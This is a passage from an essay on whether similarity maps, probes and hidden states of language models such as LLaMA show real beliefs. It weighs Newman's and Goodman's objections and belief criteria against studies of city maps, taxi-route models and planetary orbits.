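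The best argument for treating a similarity map as a picture of beliefs is that a model can represent things by matching the relations between them. LLaMA's stated distances between cities rise and fall with the real distances, even though nothing inside a computer is hundreds of kilometres from anything else. If the relations match, it seems natural to say that the model represents where the cities are.

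The mathematician Max Newman had already raised a problem with such arguments in 1928, in a reply to the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who held that we can know only the structure of the physical world. Newman pointed out that any collection of things with enough members can have any structure, because we are free to choose the relation between its members.

*Learning Effects in Concept Association* (2026), for example, includes a map of Brazil that scaling produced from the air distances between 20 state capitals. Without the names, the map is 20 dots. We can assign any 20 songs to the dots and call two songs "near" when their dots are near, and the songs then have exactly the same structure as the map. There are about 2.4 quintillion ways to assign them, all equally good.

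Hidden states allow similar freedom in fitting a map. Each hidden state in the largest Llama 2 model has 8,192 numbers, so a linear probe fitted to only 93 cities could almost always place those cities in any arrangement, even one unrelated to geography. It therefore matters that Gurnee and Tegmark tested their probes on names that weren't used to fit them.

Goodman's objection, that similarity is empty until we say in what respect things are similar, applies to the question we ask the respondent. In his example of luggage at an airport, an onlooker may group the bags by shape and colour, while the pilot cares about their weight and the passengers care about who owns them and where they are going. Asking which bags are alike, without saying in what respect, invites any of these answers. Similarly, a model that rates Brest as very like Marseille may be comparing them as ports. If we read its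 map as geographic, we would then wrongly conclude that it believes the two cities are close together.

One reply to both objections is that a real map comes with labels and anchor points. The labels answer much of Newman's objection. In Bhandari and colleagues' experiment, each point belonged to a particular city before scaling began, and the question specified the relation as distance in kilometres. Only one assignment of names to points counted as correct, and the experiment used the 92 known cities to predict where the last one should be. That prediction could be wrong, and with sentence counts it missed by more than 1,200 km. A map that we may relabel at will can never be wrong, so it can't express a belief.

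The reply is weaker for values. The map still has labels, but it can only be checked against the answers people gave. If a model's map differs from theirs, the model may be mistaken about people, or it may have answered a different question.

Labelling hidden states doesn't determine which relation between them to compare. We could use cosine, straight-line distance or a probe, and each gives a different structure. We can answer Newman's objection only if some relation matters in the model regardless of our choice, and the obvious candidate is one that the model uses to produce its answers. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) therefore adopts two conditions from the philosophical literature, that a system represents a world only if its structure matches the world's and it exploits that match.

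Naming the respect answers Goodman's objection, but it also makes the map less necessary. "How far is Brest from Paris?" is a question of fact, and we could check the reply against an atlas without scaling anything. Ku and colleagues valued similarity judgments because the answers to an open question can reveal which respects the respondent uses. The more exactly we specify the respect, the more clearly the answers express beliefs, but the less we can learn from the map beyond what we thought to ask.

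### Believing or imitating

In 2009, Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan showed that how often city names occur together in text can indicate roughly which cities are close to each other. Applying multidimensional scaling to these counts gives an approximate map of a country. A table of word counts doesn't believe anything about geography, so perhaps a language model's map doesn't show belief either.

LLaMA's map was much better than the one Bhandari and colleagues made from word counts, but counting single sentences is a crude way to use text, and a model could also have memorised tables of distances from the web. Still, learning from text doesn't rule out belief. Most people who know that Havre is in northern Montana learned it from a book or a map without ever going there.

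A stronger form of the objection is that the model reports what people would say, whether or not it is true. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, explain why this is hard to test. Researchers looking for beliefs need statements whose truth nobody disputes, but among such statements, truth correlates with other properties, such as being "believed by most Westerners". A method that seems to detect what a model takes to be true may instead be detecting what it takes to be widely believed.

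We can test whether a model distinguishes facts from popular opinion by using facts that people often get wrong. Reno is further west than San Diego, but many people think the opposite because California is west of Nevada. We could ask a model where the two cities are, and then where most people would place them. If it answers the first question correctly and gives the common mistake for the second, it distinguishes the facts from popular opinion. A model may have memorised the Reno example because it is so well known, so we should look for less familiar pairs where the shape of a state or country is also misleading.

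No such test exists for an ordinary similarity rating. The only standard for how alike violet and red are is how people judge them, so a model that predicts human ratings perfectly has made no mistakes. This applies to the colour wheel and most of the other maps that resemble human ones. They show that a model has accurate beliefs about human judgment, or at least behaves as if it does, but not whether it also makes such judgments of its own.

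### What else belief requires

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for an internal representation to count as a belief, and a representation can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

The first requirement is accuracy. The representation should be mostly right where we expect the model to be right, since otherwise it doesn't help explain the model's success. LLaMA's distances meet this requirement fairly well.

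The second criterion is coherence. A model that believes the cup is to the right of the dog should also believe that the dog is to the left of the cup, and should reject the claim that the cup is not to the right of the dog. Some methods that looked accurate have failed this test. Herrmann and Levinstein describe probes that classified statements as true or false with more than 80% accuracy. Accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when the researchers added negated statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France". We can test a map of cities for coherence by comparing the distances the model states with the coordinates it states and with its answers about which city is further north.

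The third requirement, uniformity, is that the same method of reading the representation should work across subjects. The evidence for this has improved. Garg re-examined probes that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark had trained to recognise true statements comparing numbers. The probes also recognised true Spanish-to-English translations 97% of the time, while a method based on wording alone was right 49% of the time, no better than chance. Probes trained on both plain and negated statements about cities were right about negated translations 96% to 99% of the time. These probes come closer to reading beliefs than a similarity map does, because they separate what the model treats as true from what it treats as false.

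The last requirement is that the model uses the representation when it decides what to output. Correct answers alone don't show this. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each holding 1,000 discs, until all are full. A program that picks columns at random, without any record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

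Vafa and colleagues then trained models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Nearly all the turns the models suggested were legal. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the models' routes, it contained streets running in impossible directions and nonexistent flyovers. The models also navigated badly after forced detours. The researchers concluded that the models were very far from having learned the real map.

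Beckmann and colleagues examined the hidden states of one of these models and found a much better map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell with at least 90% accuracy whether the taxi was there. They also altered the hidden states to indicate that the taxi was at an intersection next to its destination. For 99.3% of the intersections they could test, the model at least once made the turn that would reach the destination from there. The model therefore had an accurate map and used it. It went wrong mainly on long, difficult rides, when its signal for the current position grew weak and similar signals for other intersections interfered.

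A model may produce a distorted similarity map because it has false beliefs, or because it has true ones and sometimes fails to apply them. Inferring its beliefs from its answers alone is therefore risky.

Hidden states can mislead too. In the taxi model, intersections had the most similar hidden states when they allowed the same turns, and being close together in Manhattan mattered less. A similarity map would therefore put two distant corners side by side if a taxi could turn the same ways at both, even though the model represents where each one is.

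A belief should also be usable in new tasks. Someone who knows where Brest is can use that knowledge to plan a holiday as well as to answer a geography question. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this by training a model to predict the orbits of planets, which it did well even for solar systems it hadn't seen. They then trained it further on a small set of examples to predict the force acting on each planet. If the model had learned Newton's law of gravitation from the orbits, this should have been easy. Instead, its predictions implied a nonsensical law, which changed with the set of examples used. In the board game Othello, models given new tasks tended to treat positions alike if they allowed the same legal moves, much as the taxi model grouped its intersections.

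The taxi and orbit models learned from one narrow kind of data, so their failures may not carry over to models trained on much of the internet. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) examines general language models. The researchers described a walk over a grid in the prompt and trained a probe to find the grid's layout in the hidden states. They then disrupted the part of the hidden states that the probe read, and compared the effect with disrupting a random part of the same size. They ran this test with and without worked examples in the prompt, and found that the examples led models to use the layout. A model can therefore contain a map that doesn't affect its answers until the prompt includes worked examples.

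### Beliefs that a map can't express

Even a map that met all these requirements would show only a model's beliefs about how things are arranged, which leaves out much of what we might want to know about the model.

Negation is the simplest case. Suppose we scale sentences instead of cities, including "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is not the capital of France". A respondent might put them close together because they share nearly all their words, or far apart because they contradict each other. Either way, someone who accepts the first sentence and someone who accepts the second would agree on how alike the two are, so their maps could be identical. To tell the respondents apart, we would have to find out which sentences each accepts, as probes for truth try to do.

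The map also leaves out causes, for a similar reason. One person may think that a falling barometer causes a storm, while another knows that low air pressure causes both. Both people would rate "barometer" and "storm" as closely related. They would disagree about whether breaking the barometer could prevent the storm, but the distances on the map would not show this disagreement.

A map also can't show probabilities, because each item gets one point whether the respondent is certain or guessing. When Bhandari and colleagues left out the state, LLaMA's continuations of "Albany is near" clustered around two cities, Albany in New York and Albany in California, about 4,100 km apart. If a model measured distances from each Albany half the time, its average distance to each would be about 2,050 km. A map made from these averages could put Albany somewhere in the middle of the country, where the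 model never placed it. Detecting this problem would require recording how much the answers vary, which the map doesn't show.

Single facts mostly disappear from the map as well. Brest and Toulon both have large naval bases. A model that knows this may rate the two cities as slightly more alike than a model that doesn't, which would move their points a little closer together. But the same shift could come from believing that both have good seafood, or that they are about the same size, so we have to ask the model directly to find out whether it knows about the naval base in Brest.
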